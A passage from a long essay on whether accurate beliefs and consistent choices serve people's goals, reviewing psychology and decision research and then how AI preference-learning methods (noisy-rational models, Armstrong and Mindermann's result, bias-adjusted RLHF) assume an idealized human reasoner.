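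A bolder answer is to accept Kelly's verdict and deny that it has any authority. Someone who believes that there are 6,000 grains is epistemically irrational, just as someone who moves a rook diagonally is breaking the rules of chess, but Stich could still ask why anyone should want to be rational in this sense. Kelly and Stich are partly answering different questions, since Kelly asks what a person should believe given her evidence and Stich asks which kind of mind she should want. If the genie offered to make the widow's mind less responsive to evidence about her husband, Kelly could say that accepting would make her less rational without saying whether she should accept. Philosophers still study the rules for belief and its value together, as Gélineau (2025) does in *The true, the good and the justified*, a collection of essays submitted as a doctoral dissertation at MIT.

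Siegel (2019) argued in *Epistemic Rationality* that instrumental reasoning itself depends on a relation between evidence and belief that is independent of our goals. Suppose a woman takes aspirin to cure a headache. She is reasonable only if her evidence supports the belief that aspirin works. If the evidence supported this belief only because holding it served her goals, she would need evidence that holding it served them. That evidence would support its conclusion only if believing the conclusion also served her goals, and so on forever. To stop the regress, some evidence must support some beliefs regardless of her goals.

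Siegel is right about evidential support, but a pragmatist can accept that. Evidence that raises the probability that aspirin works does so for everyone, and Stich's own test uses probabilities that don't depend on anyone's wishes. Stich can still deny that a high probability is enough to make a belief worth having. The widow's evidence may make it almost certain that her husband was unfaithful, but she can still ask whether she would be better off never having looked at it.

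## Do accurate beliefs and consistent choices get people more of what they want?

The widow can only guess whether she would have been better off not looking. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people who judge themselves accurately are generally happier, and whether people who choose consistently are generally richer or make fewer serious mistakes. Loewer's proof that free information is worth having cannot answer these questions, because it describes an ideal reasoner.

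### Flattering views of oneself

Many psychologists used to think that people need an accurate view of themselves, the world and the future to be mentally healthy. Taylor and Brown disputed this in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). They reviewed research in which most people thought too well of themselves, exaggerated their control over events and were too optimistic, and argued that these illusions help people to be happy and care about others. If they were right, correcting our opinions of ourselves would harm most of us, and Stich would have a much more common example of useful error than a mistake that saves someone from a plane crash.

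Colvin and Block attacked the evidence that illusions do people good. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages of their original article, which only described illusions as common among ordinary people and much rarer among people in low spirits. The argument that illusions are beneficial, they said, came in the next section. Hundreds of studies followed, and reviewers still disagreed about what they showed.

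*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. It examined how self-enhancement, the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself, related to how satisfied, cheerful and free from depression people were, and to what others thought of them.

| Measure of success | Studies | People | Link with self-enhancement |
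|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own report of well-being | 237 | 117,141 | 0.18 |
| The same, in studies that checked the self-view against a test or other people's ratings | 25 | 5,589 | 0.20 |
| Well-being as rated by others, such as friends or relatives | 29 | 4,760 | 0.12 |
| Well-being as rated by mental health experts | 6 | 681 | 0.25 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 10 | 1,432 | 0.14 |
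| Strangers' general opinion of the person | 22 | 3,633 | 0.11 |
| General opinion of people who had met the person before | 30 | 7,201 | −0.04 |

All the figures are correlations except the one for later well-being, which is a similar measure from a regression. The last figure is too close to zero to count as a real effect. The link with well-being was about as strong in East Asian samples as in American ones, and it held for people in difficult circumstances such as illness. But it is weak, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in self-reported well-being.

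A person who exaggerates her talents may exaggerate her happiness too. The blog Replication Index has raised this objection to research that relies on self-reports for both. The ratings by other people, especially those by mental health experts, partly address this problem, although only six studies used experts.

Another worry is that some of the studies may not have measured illusions. The most direct test is to compare someone's opinion of herself with a benchmark, such as her estimate of her intelligence with her score on an intelligence test. Most of the studies used easier methods, such as questionnaires about narcissism or about wanting to make a good impression. Others asked people to compare themselves with their peers, but someone who calls herself a better leader than most may be right. Dufner and colleagues found almost the same correlation with and without a benchmark, so they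 concluded that it was due to the inflated opinion and not to actual ability.

Even if people who think highly of themselves are happier, it does not follow that false beliefs make them happier, because a high opinion of oneself can be accurate. Suppose Ann and Bob both rate their reasoning at 8 out of 10, but Ann scores 8 on tests and Bob scores 5. Carl rates himself at 5 and is right. If Ann and Bob are equally happy and Carl is less so, happiness is associated with the high rating and not with overestimating oneself. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared six hypotheses about self-perception and adjustment in five studies with 2,823 people. High self-ratings predicted most measures of adjustment best, though in some cases inflation had an effect of its own. People who want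 to think highly of their abilities can therefore do so without a false belief if they improve them.

Some of the studies that found harm had a flawed method. In three of them, researchers measured self-enhancement by subtracting friends' ratings of a person from the person's own rating, and then asked the same friends how well adjusted the person was. Two people, Dora and Eric, might both rate their leadership at 7. Dora's friends like her and give her 8 for leadership and 8 for happiness, while Eric's friends don't much like him and give him 5 for both. Dora scores −1 for self-enhancement and Eric scores +2, so self-enhancement seems to go with unhappiness even if the two are equally happy. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between self-enhancement and adjustment in these studies and set them aside.

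The meta-analysis supports Stich's and Hazlett's view that people need not see themselves accurately to be happy. It also fits poorly with Bishop and Trout's principle that better reasoners tend to get better results, at least when the result is contentment. But it covers only beliefs about oneself, one of the subjects on which McGrath thought a useful mind might be inaccurate. It does not show that people would be happier with false beliefs about their medicines or their brakes. None of the studies randomly assigned people to think well of themselves for years, so something else, such as a secure childhood, could cause both the flattering opinions and the happiness. Controlling for earlier well-being makes it less likely that happiness came first, but does not rule out a common cause.

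### Sadder but wiser

Taylor and Brown's point about people in low spirits had a famous source. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published experiments in which students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over it. The amount of control is the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

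Suppose the light comes on after 15 of a student's 20 presses, and also 15 of the 20 times when she doesn't press. Her control over the light is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, although pressing seems to work three times out of four. Nondepressed students tended to claim some control when the light came on often. Depressed students made this mistake much less. Psychologists called the result depressive realism, and many people took it to mean that depressed people are sadder but wiser.

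Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the button task with about 250 online workers and 134 students, using newer measures of accuracy. They found no link between symptoms of depression and how much people overestimated their control. A defender of the original work, quoted in Jordan News (*Sadder but wiser?*), objected that they had repeated only the second of the four experiments, the one with the least robust findings. She added that depressive realism appears only under certain conditions, and that nobody should say depressed people see the world more accurately in general.

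Whether depressed people seem more accurate depends on the conditions. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* describes a test of patients with a clinical diagnosis, who were consistently more negative than other people and no more likely to use the right method for estimating control. When they did seem more accurate, in rounds where nobody had any control, it was largely because they had applied the wrong method to less accurate information. Someone who always answers "none" will be right whenever the button does nothing and wrong whenever it works, a flaw that Bishop and Trout's reliability score would expose.

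The idea that accuracy and unhappiness go together has therefore lost one of its best-known supports, and Taylor and Brown have lost part of their original evidence. This helps the defenders of truth only a little, because none of these experimenters measured whether people who judged their control correctly did better in life. Moore thinks they should. In a Neuroscience News account of the replication, *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, he pointed out that we are unsure how much control we have over our careers, health and friendships, and that knowing would help us make good choices. Loewer makes the same argument about the vendor, who has the easier task of judging the weather.

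### Fitness and truth

Stich and Lycan disagreed about whether natural selection would give us true beliefs, and neither had much evidence. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators have since studied a version of the question with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated creatures with different strategies compete and the successful ones leave more offspring. Mark et al. (2010) compared creatures that perceive parts of the world as they are with creatures whose perception is an "interface", like a computer desktop. Desktop icons help us use the machine, but their colors and positions don't resemble anything inside it. Perception could similarly guide an animal to what is good for it while saving the time and energy that a more faithful picture would need.

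A small example shows how such a creature can win. Suppose a plant contains 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, each equally likely, and an animal has to choose between two plants. It can sort plants into only two kinds. If it always needs a moderate amount of salt, plants with 2 or 3 units are worth 10 to it and the others nothing. Now suppose instead that it needs a little salt on some days, when only plants with 1 or 2 units are worth 10, and a lot on other days, when only plants with 3 or 4 units are. Its average payoffs are:

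| What the animal can tell apart | It always needs a moderate amount | Its needs change from day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with less salt (1–2) from plants with more (3–4) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Plants with a medium amount (2–3) from the rest (1 or 4) | 7.5 | 5 |

When its needs are fixed, the animal does better if it sees plants only as "good" or "bad" and can't tell which contain more salt. Hoffman would say that its perception is tuned to fitness and hides which amounts are larger. One could also say that it perceives a different fact, whether a plant contains a medium amount of salt. Loewer reached the same conclusion about Harry, that a belief tailored to someone's needs does no better than the truth about a more useful question.

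Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues proved a general theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020). They assumed that perception involves inferring the state of the world from sensory evidence, and compared two strategies. A creature with the truth strategy works out which state is most likely and acts as if it held. A creature with the fitness strategy chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, without trying to settle which state is true. They proved that the fitness strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of perceptual states a creature can have.

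For example, a berry's color might mean that it is 60% likely to be wholesome, which is worth 5, and 40% likely to be poisonous, which is worth −20. The truth strategist concludes that the berry is wholesome and eats it, for an average of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. The fitness strategist leaves it alone and gets 0. Loewer's vendor would also leave it alone, because she has accurate degrees of belief and weighs the possible results by them. The theorem counts against minds that turn a probable guess into a certainty before acting on it. It is consistent with Loewer's proof and gives no reason to prefer a mind with inaccurate probabilities.

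Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argued that Hoffman's reasoning works only on an extremely simplified view of how creatures get information, one that suits an animal responding to a single cue. An animal that has to combine several pieces of information to work out what would be useful does best by first forming a picture of the facts. The animal whose need for salt changes from day to day, for example, has to combine what it perceives about the salt in a plant with information about how much its body needs. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. reached a similar conclusion about changing environments, where their version of Hoffman's model favored creatures whose vision is at least partly accurate.

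Martínez's reply seems to apply especially well to people, because their needs change far more than this animal's and they use the same belief for many purposes. It supports Kornblith's view that minds serving varied goals will need many truths. Hoffman's examples still count against the view that selection favors truth for its own sake. But all of this work is mathematics and simulation, and it measures success by number of offspring. A couple who want no children, or a monk, would not accept that as a measure of how well their reasoning serves them.

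### Looking for the cost of inconsistency

The money pump argument describes what could happen to someone with circular preferences. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for people to whom this had happened, and for any other evidence that breaking the coherence norms leaves people worse off.

| Rule | How people break it | What they searched | Evidence of cost |
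|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | 107 articles | Nobody had become a money pump |
| Procedural invariance | Choosing one lottery but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 articles | Four tested for a cost, and people made fewer or cheaper errors once they lost money |
| Descriptive invariance | Choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently | 11 articles, then several hundred on the effects of wording | Almost none, apart from a few studies of negotiation |
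| Irrelevant alternatives | Switching from A to B because C has become available | 200 articles | None |

The lottery case shows how inconsistent choices can lose people money. One gamble offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average values are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people prefer to play the first but ask a higher price for the second. Suppose a man values the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell him the second for $5, swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy the first back for $3, leaving him with no gamble and $2 less than he started with.

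When experimenters did this, people learned to avoid the reversal. In one study, a third of the choices showed it at first, but fewer than 5% did after nine rounds of such trading. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third study, all but 2 of 54 people stopped reversing.

Arkes and colleagues took these results to show that inconsistency does little lasting harm, but the results fit the view of those who defend the formal standard at least as well. Participants lost money, and when they noticed, they changed their choices, though not their opinion about whether the inconsistency was a mistake. This is close to what the standard's defenders predict. However, it also suggests that people need not check their preferences in advance, since they can wait until an inconsistency causes a loss, provided that the loss is visible and small.

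Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples in which breaking the rules had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule. That study and Tversky and Kahneman's bets for real money came closest to showing harm. Arkes and colleagues warned that the lack of evidence doesn't show that breaking the rules is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish.

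Some evidence suggests the opposite. Arkes and colleagues describe a study of more than 800 people and 72 problems. People whose choices violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more than the others, even after controlling for income, success at school and attitude to risk. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with Bayes' theorem and close to the medical evidence. Consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But a single medical topic is a narrow test, and most of the economists had probably never thought hard about it.

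An animal can also do well with preferences that seem to run in a circle. In a model that Arkes and colleagues cite, an animal must find food in winter without being eaten. Patch A is completely safe but offers only a 50% chance of food at each step. Patches B and C carry the same tiny risk of death and offer a 55% and a 75% chance. At moderate energy reserves, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. This is probably because an animal with C available can stay in safety for now and rebuild its reserves quickly later, while one with only B must start rebuilding earlier. By Broome's argument about the sugar, though, "A with C in reserve" and "A with B in reserve" are different options, so the animal's preferences do not really run in a circle.

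Arkes and colleagues do not think that consistency is worthless. They describe an experiment in which 27 legal professionals and 127 law students judged rape cases that turned on DNA evidence. When the figures came as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and 1% of the students could work out how likely it was that the defendant was the source of the DNA. When the same figures came as numbers of people, 68% and 44% could. The wording also changed the verdicts:

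| How the evidence was worded | Professionals who found the defendant guilty | Students who found the defendant guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 45% | 55% |
| Numbers of people | 32% | 33% |

Jurors who react differently to the same facts depending on how an expert phrases them lose no money, but a defendant may go to prison as a result. A search for people who lost money through their own inconsistency would miss this case.

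### Wealth and bad decisions

Some of the best evidence that consistent choices get people more of what they want came after the 2011 survey of researchers. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested members of 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided tokens between a blue and a red account, and the computer then picked one account at random to pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round.

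Suppose that in one round a woman can have up to 100 blue tokens, up to 50 red ones, or a mixture on the line between, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round she could have had the mixture she chose in the other, plus extra tokens. If she prefers more tokens to fewer, no set of utilities can account for both choices. Her inconsistency also left her worse off here. She could have taken 33 of each color in both rounds and been guaranteed 33 tokens, but she chose a gamble with equal chances of 20 and 40, which pays 30 on average.

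Choi and colleagues scored how close each person's choices came to perfect consistency. People who scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) had 15 to 19% more household wealth. The researchers allowed for current income, education and family structure. In an earlier version of the article, they reported that the result changed little when they also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

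Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, used a broader test. Its seven tasks measured, among other things, whether people's choices changed with the wording, whether their estimates of risk were consistent with one another, whether they stuck with bad choices because of money already spent, and whether they were overconfident. The researchers compared the combined score with a questionnaire about bad outcomes that can follow from poor decisions. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, a later analysis of these outcomes, includes events as serious as declaring bankruptcy. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation, and a link remained when the researchers allowed for cognitive ability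 and social background.

Both studies favor the formal standard, and they are better evidence than the failure to find money pumps because they look at people's lives as well as laboratory bets. But neither can show that consistency made anyone richer or saved anyone from bankruptcy. People with money may become more consistent because they get more practice at financial choices, and people worried about their debts may concentrate less on an experimenter's tokens. A third trait, such as patience or care, could improve both test performance and savings, and statistical controls remove only the influence of what the researchers measured well. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also combined consistency with other skills, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, so a veritist could attribute part of their result to accurate beliefs.

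Researchers could test this better by teaching a randomly chosen group of people to make more consistent choices and checking years later whether they had more savings and fewer regrets than the others. The teaching is feasible, since targeted lessons have already improved high-school students' decision-making. Stich's question about feasible alternatives would also apply, because pupils might gain more from spending the time on cooking or French.

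### Whose success?

Dufner and colleagues measured success by life satisfaction and a good reputation, Hoffman and his collaborators by offspring, and Choi and colleagues by wealth in euros. Choosing any of these measures means taking a side in the dispute, because people who want other things would score the same lives differently. A woman who gives away everything she earns is a failure by Choi's measure. A widow who would rather know the truth about her husband would not agree that she was better off deceived, even if she reported being more satisfied.

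The meta-analysis of self-enhancement shows that, even within a single set of data, whether an illusion helps people can depend on their goal. People with inflated views of their own competence and drive tended to be happier. Strangers also saw them as more dominant and capable (a correlation of 0.25), but others rated them as slightly less warm and trustworthy (−0.10). On these averages, overrating his abilities might help a man who wants to feel good or impress an interviewer, but hurt one who wants people to trust him. A researcher who had measured only one of these outcomes would have concluded that the illusion was good for people, or that it was bad for them.

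Hardly anyone wants to go bankrupt, whatever their other goals, so measuring bankruptcy, as Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did, assumes less about what people want than measuring wealth does. Wealth is still a reasonable stand-in for goals that researchers haven't asked about, because money is useful for many purposes. But such measures capture only what most people want, while Stich's account is about what is best for a particular person.

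To test the pragmatic account directly, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted, assess how they reasoned, and check later whether they had got it. None of these researchers did that. Such a study would not be simple, because people can be wrong about what they will value, as Kahneman found. A participant who wanted a promotion at 30 may be glad at 40 that she never got it, and the researchers would then have to decide whether her reasoning had failed.

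## Which reasoner do preference-learning methods assume?

Researchers can ask the woman who wanted a promotion at 30 what she thinks of it at 40, but a value learner often has only people's choices to go on. Every method for inferring what people want from their choices therefore assumes an idealized reasoner.

Economists who infer preferences directly from purchases assume that buyers make no mistakes. The first methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior, assumed nearly the same thing. They looked for the reward function under which the person's behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Newer methods allow for mistakes, but their designers still have to specify what counts as a mistake.

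### Choices with noise

The most common model takes a perfect reasoner and adds noise. It gives the probability that a person chooses option *c* as

P(*c*) = exp(β × *U*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × *U*(*o*))

Here *U* is what an option is worth to her on average, the sum covers all the options *o*, and exp(*x*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when β, the "rationality parameter", is 0, the person chooses at random, and that as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

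Take the woman who can bet either that Linda is a bank teller, which is worth 50 cents on average, or that Linda is a feminist bank teller, which is worth 40. If she wants only money, the model gives these results:

| β (per cent of value) | Chance that she takes the better bet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

However low β is, the modeled chooser never favors the worse bet, but people sometimes do. In Tversky and Kahneman's die game, 65% of the students who played for real money chose a longer sequence that was less likely to win. A learner that uses this model therefore has to infer that the students liked the longer sequence for its own sake. The more people make the same mistake, the stronger the preference it infers.

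The formula also multiplies β by *U*, so its predictions stay the same if someone cares twice as much about money and chooses half as carefully. Designers usually get around this by setting β to a constant. Companies that train language models with human feedback, for example, ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward function to the comparisons. They typically use the same β for every rater and question, which gives an expert's considered judgment no more weight than a tired person's guess.

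### 100 now or 110 next week

Suppose a woman takes 100 now over 110 in a week, but prefers 110 in five weeks to 100 in four. Both choices follow if she values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + *k* × weeks), with *k* = 0.12:

| Choice | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, or in one week | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| In four weeks, or in five | 67.6 | 68.8 | 110 |

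Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. If she follows the formula, she will change her mind about the later pair about 12 days before the 100 is due. But we can't tell from the formula whether her impatience is part of what she wants or a mistake in how she pursues it.

A learner might treat her two choices as noisy. If its idealized reasoner discounts at a steady rate, each week of waiting cuts a payment's value by the same percentage, so 110 is either always worth an extra week's wait or never worth it. Her choices conflict under this assumption, so the learner must count one of them as a mistake. The simplest compromise is to infer that she is nearly indifferent both times, which a steady rate of about 9% a week would imply.

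It might instead treat her impatience as an error to correct. On this reading, she wants the larger sum, as she recognizes when both payments are far off, but the prospect of immediate money distracts her. Or it might treat both choices as reflecting what she wants. She wants the larger sum, but having money today is worth more than 10 to her.

| Reading | What the learner records | What it does about the payments in four and five weeks |
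|---|---|---|
| Noise | She hardly minds which she gets | Arranges whichever is easier |
| Impatience to correct | She wants the larger sum | Commits her to the 110 now, so that she can't switch |
| Two sincere wants | She wants the larger sum, and also money on the day | Leaves the choice open, and lets her take the 100 when it comes |

More observation could rule out noise. If she made the same pair of choices 20 times in a row, a learner that treated each choice as a coin toss would assign that run a probability of about one in a trillion. The other two readings are much harder to tell apart. She might pay a small fee today to lock in the 110, which would show that she now wants to overrule her later choice. But in four weeks she might pay another to undo the lock.

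The standards of good reasoning don't settle it either. Defenders of formal consistency can tell her that her choices are inconsistent, but she could fix that by always taking the 100 or by always waiting. The learner can't use the pragmatic account to choose between these policies without knowing what she values.

### Modeling the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced the noisy perfect reasoner with a family of flawed ones. Each possible person in their model has wants, beliefs that may be false, a noise level that works like β, a discount strength *k* and a type. Some people do not discount. A "Naive" person discounts like the woman above but expects her preferences to stay the same, while a "Sophisticated" person knows that her preferences will change and plans for it. The program uses Bayes' theorem to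 work out how probable each possible person is, given what somebody did.

In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her as she eats it and −8 one step later, the vegetarian meal is worth 2 as she eats it and 10 one step later, and *k* = 1. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café six, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 to her and the meal 2/7 + 10/8 = 1.54, so she heads for the café. Two steps later the doughnut is worth 2.33 and the meal 2.07, so she gives in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees this, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

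Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. They first showed 120 people the two routes, after earlier trips that suggested the character liked the café best. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the character gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other people, who knew nothing about the character, wrote their own explanations. They and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route, and both rated false beliefs and different tastes above temptation. An example of a false belief is that Alice might not have known there was a nearer doughnut shop.

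In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and the program assigned this a probability of 59%. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program would have inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even perfect agreement would show only that the program interprets people's choices as other people do. Evans and colleagues recognized this and listed a better standard among their priorities. The program also compares the café and the doughnut by their undiscounted values, 12 and 2 in the example above, so it assumes that impatience is an error before it has data on anyone's choices. That assumption seems right for the smoker Evans and colleagues describe, who smokes every day and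 wishes she could stop, but less obviously right for someone who simply enjoys doughnuts.

Listing people's biases one at a time also has a practical problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list may be incomplete. If the designers leave out a bias, the program has to explain that bias's effects as noise, wants or false beliefs.

### What behavior can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that a learner can't solve this problem by inferring people's mistakes as well as their wants and preferring simple explanations. They call the way a person gets from wants to behavior a planner. Given a reward function, a planner specifies what the person would do in every situation, so it contains all her rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain someone if together they produce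 exactly what she does. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer couldn't help.

Many different pairs still explain the same behavior. For the woman with the delayed payments, they include these:

| How she pursues what she wants | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She discounts by the formula | As much money as possible |
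| She would act this way whatever she wanted | Nothing |
| She does whatever is best at each step | To do exactly what she does |
| She does whatever is worst at each step | Not to do what she does |
| She acts as a discounter with the opposite wants would | As little money as possible |

Any reward function is compatible with her behavior, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behavior.

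Most of these explanations look silly, but a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of her behavior contains that behavior, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of what she does. The three middle rows of the table are hardly longer than that description, since each adds only a short instruction to it, such as "whatever she does, count it as 1 and everything else as 0". The last row is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the wants and the planner.

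The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones. It has to record how strong each bias is in each situation, and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments that vary between cultures and between people, and a person may change her mind about what was rational when she hears a new argument. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore probably mean choosing a wrong one. Acting on a wrong explanation can do serious harm, because whatever a learner does without knowing the reward function, some possible reward function makes that at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

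The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restricted their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Even then, they gave only informal reasons for thinking that the sensible explanation is longer, and called this a conjecture. The argument about opposite wants doesn't depend on the conjecture, because if we can describe a woman who wants money, we can describe one who wants to be rid of it in about as many words.

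Asking her doesn't solve the problem. If she says she regrets taking the 100, her remark is one more piece of behavior, and the learner needs a further assumption to treat it as a sincere report of what she wants. The argument resembles the suggestion that Stich's case against truth also applies to desires, since someone who interpreted a person differently could attribute different desires to her.

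Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that designers have to build some of these assumptions into a learner.

If we assume only that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can exclude the woman who wants nothing, the one who does whatever is worst, and the one who wants as little money as possible. But we can't exclude the woman who wants to do exactly what she does, because she succeeds every time. To exclude her, we must say that some of her choices are mistakes, and to help her we must say which ones. As Broome pointed out about the sugar, we can excuse any choice by crediting the chooser with a detailed enough want.

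### Thinking as an expense

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which people make the best use of limited time and thinking power. On this view, habits save people from planning when time is short, and people may overestimate extreme events because they consider only a few possibilities, chosen in a sensible way. Designers model the limits on thinking and work out which mistakes to expect, instead of listing biases.

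Of the two strategies introduced earlier, the slow one was worth using only if a right answer was worth more than about 193 minutes of the woman's time. If she uses the quick one, a learner that assumes she uses her time well can infer that the answer is worth less than that to her. When she gets the answer wrong, the learner doesn't conclude that she wanted the wrong answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that such a learner would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer.

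They say this "may avoid" the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It does exclude several of the silly explanations, since someone who made the best use of her thinking wouldn't work steadily against her own wants, and someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to spend half an hour on a question. But it does this by assuming something about how people reason, and Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs such an assumption. So it follows their advice and doesn't refute their result.

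Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and doubted it, because they thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and wrongly assumed that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies to the claim that our biases were best for our ancestors, but it is weaker against a learner that assumes only that people have found efficient ways to pursue their own goals.

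A more serious problem is that the learner must also know how heavily a person weighs time spent thinking. If the woman weighed each minute twice as heavily, her use of the quick strategy would show only that the answer was worth less than about 387. A learner that could set a new weight for every decision could make any choice look sensible, so the designers need an independent measure of that weight, such as how long people take over similar problems.

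Resource rationality also helps little with the delayed payments. If the woman grabbed the 100 in two seconds and spent ten minutes choosing the 110, the learner would have some reason to favor the 110. If she thought equally hard both times, it would have no such reason, because wanting money today isn't a failure to think. For cases like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a learner could record several scales of value separately and leave some choices unranked. It could then represent two sincere wants, but it would still need a way to decide what to do.

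### Discounting suspect answers

Two papers from May 2026 change the noisy reasoner in different ways. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one human judgment to the next. A language model looks at the question, the possible answers and the one the person preferred, and estimates the probability *D* that the preference reflects a bias. The new β is

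β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s* × (*t* − *D*)))

where *t* is a threshold and *s* controls how sharply β falls as *D* passes it. With *s* = 10 and *t* = 0.5, for example, a judgment with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. If three raters say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller and a fourth disagrees, the fourth can outweigh the other three.

They tested this on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to bring out biases, including the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. The simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger set, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. Training the same model on the same judgments with a fixed β lowered this to about 2%. Raising or lowering the fixed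 β didn't help, which makes sense, because changing the weight of every judgment equally still leaves most of the weight on the biased answers.

The method depends on how well the judge identifies bias. The adjusted β beat the fixed one by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but there was almost no gain for four kinds that it identified less than 55% of the time. The method also depends on some raters judging correctly, because a low β makes the learner ignore a judgment without supplying the correct one. When the simulated raters were biased five times out of six, the score fell to 53.5%.

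Most importantly, each question came with an answer that the researchers treated as correct. That is reasonable for the Linda question, and it means their idealized reasoner follows the rules of logic and probability. But they also list hyperbolic discounting among the biases that distort people's feedback. A judge that treated it as a bias would give a low β to the woman's choice of 100 now but not to her choice of 110 later, and the learner would conclude that she wanted the larger sum. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. For the delayed payments, though, such experiments show that people's choices conflict, but not which choice to disregard.

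### Watching someone learn

The other paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), deals with people who haven't yet found out what they like. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a system that treated her first choices as her settled preferences would misjudge her. The researchers asked what an observer can work out from seeing her choices but not how much she enjoys each film.

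The answer depends on the kind of learner she is. Suppose only that her choices improve, so that the average enjoyment she misses by not always picking the best genre shrinks toward zero. The observer can then find her favorite nearly as well as she does by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. But it may never learn how she ranks the rest. If she watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether she loves them and hates everything else or likes every genre equally and watches thrillers out of habit.

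Suppose instead that she follows the β model, using her current estimates of how much she likes each genre, and that these estimates become accurate over time. She will then keep choosing the others now and again, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. If *p* is the share of her choices that go to a genre, the observer's estimate is

*R* = (log *p* − average of log *p* over all genres) ÷ β

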